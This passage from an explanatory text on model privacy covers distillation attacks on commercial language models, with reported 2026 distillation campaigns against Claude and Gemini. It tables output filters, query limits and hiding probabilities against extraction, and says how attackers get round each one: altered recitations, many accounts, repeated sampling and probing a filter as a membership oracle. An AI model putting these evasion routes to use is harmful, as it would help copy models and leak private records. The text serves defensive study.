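Differential privacy protects the records a model was trained on, but it doesn't stop others from copying the model's abilities. A competitor can ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The competitor doesn't get the original weights, but it may get a model that does much the same things.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported the same month that somebody had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy its reasoning, and OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American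 models. These are accusations by competitors, based on account records that outsiders can't inspect. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the copied answers improved the other models.

A copy can also spread private data. If a model's answer reproduces part of a clinic letter, the competitor may train on that answer, and the copy may then reproduce the same text.

### Controls on a model that is already trained

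A developer that offers access to a model through its own computers can still restrict the model's outputs. These controls don't work for an open-weight release, because anyone running the model can remove them.

| Control | What it makes harder | How attackers get round it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Reciting long passages | Asking for a slightly altered version, or for shorter pieces | Blocks some harmless answers; needs the letters, or hashes of their passages |
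| Query limit | Copying the model; guessing secrets | Spreading questions over many accounts | Inconveniences heavy users |
| Withholding probabilities | Membership tests; recovering weights | Asking the same question many times and counting the answers | Customers can't see how sure the model is |

Output filters work best against accidental copying. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini's filter sometimes cut off a recitation, but they found settings that avoided this. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2023 that a filter for exact copies misses copies with small changes. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out the same year that a filter can also leak data. If it blocks a sentence only when the sentence is in the training set, an attacker can test a guess by getting the model to repeat it and seeing whether the filter blocks it. The developer could reduce this risk by also blocking anything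 that looks like a patient's details, whether or not it is in the letters.

Query limits slow attackers more than they stop them. The Harry Potter extractions took between 52 and 480 continuation requests on the three models that recited most of the book, so a limit of 100 requests a day would have delayed the longest by less than a week. The campaign Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is no more than a busy customer might send. Limits are more useful when the developer knows who its customers are. The hospital could have one account for each doctor, with a contract that forbids distillation.

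Withholding probabilities takes little effort and is worth doing. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini used the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned to recover the whole final layer of two of its smaller models, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards. The membership attacks in *Truth Serum* also relied on the model's confidence. But hiding probabilities does little to prevent recitation, since all four commercial models output their passages as ordinary text.
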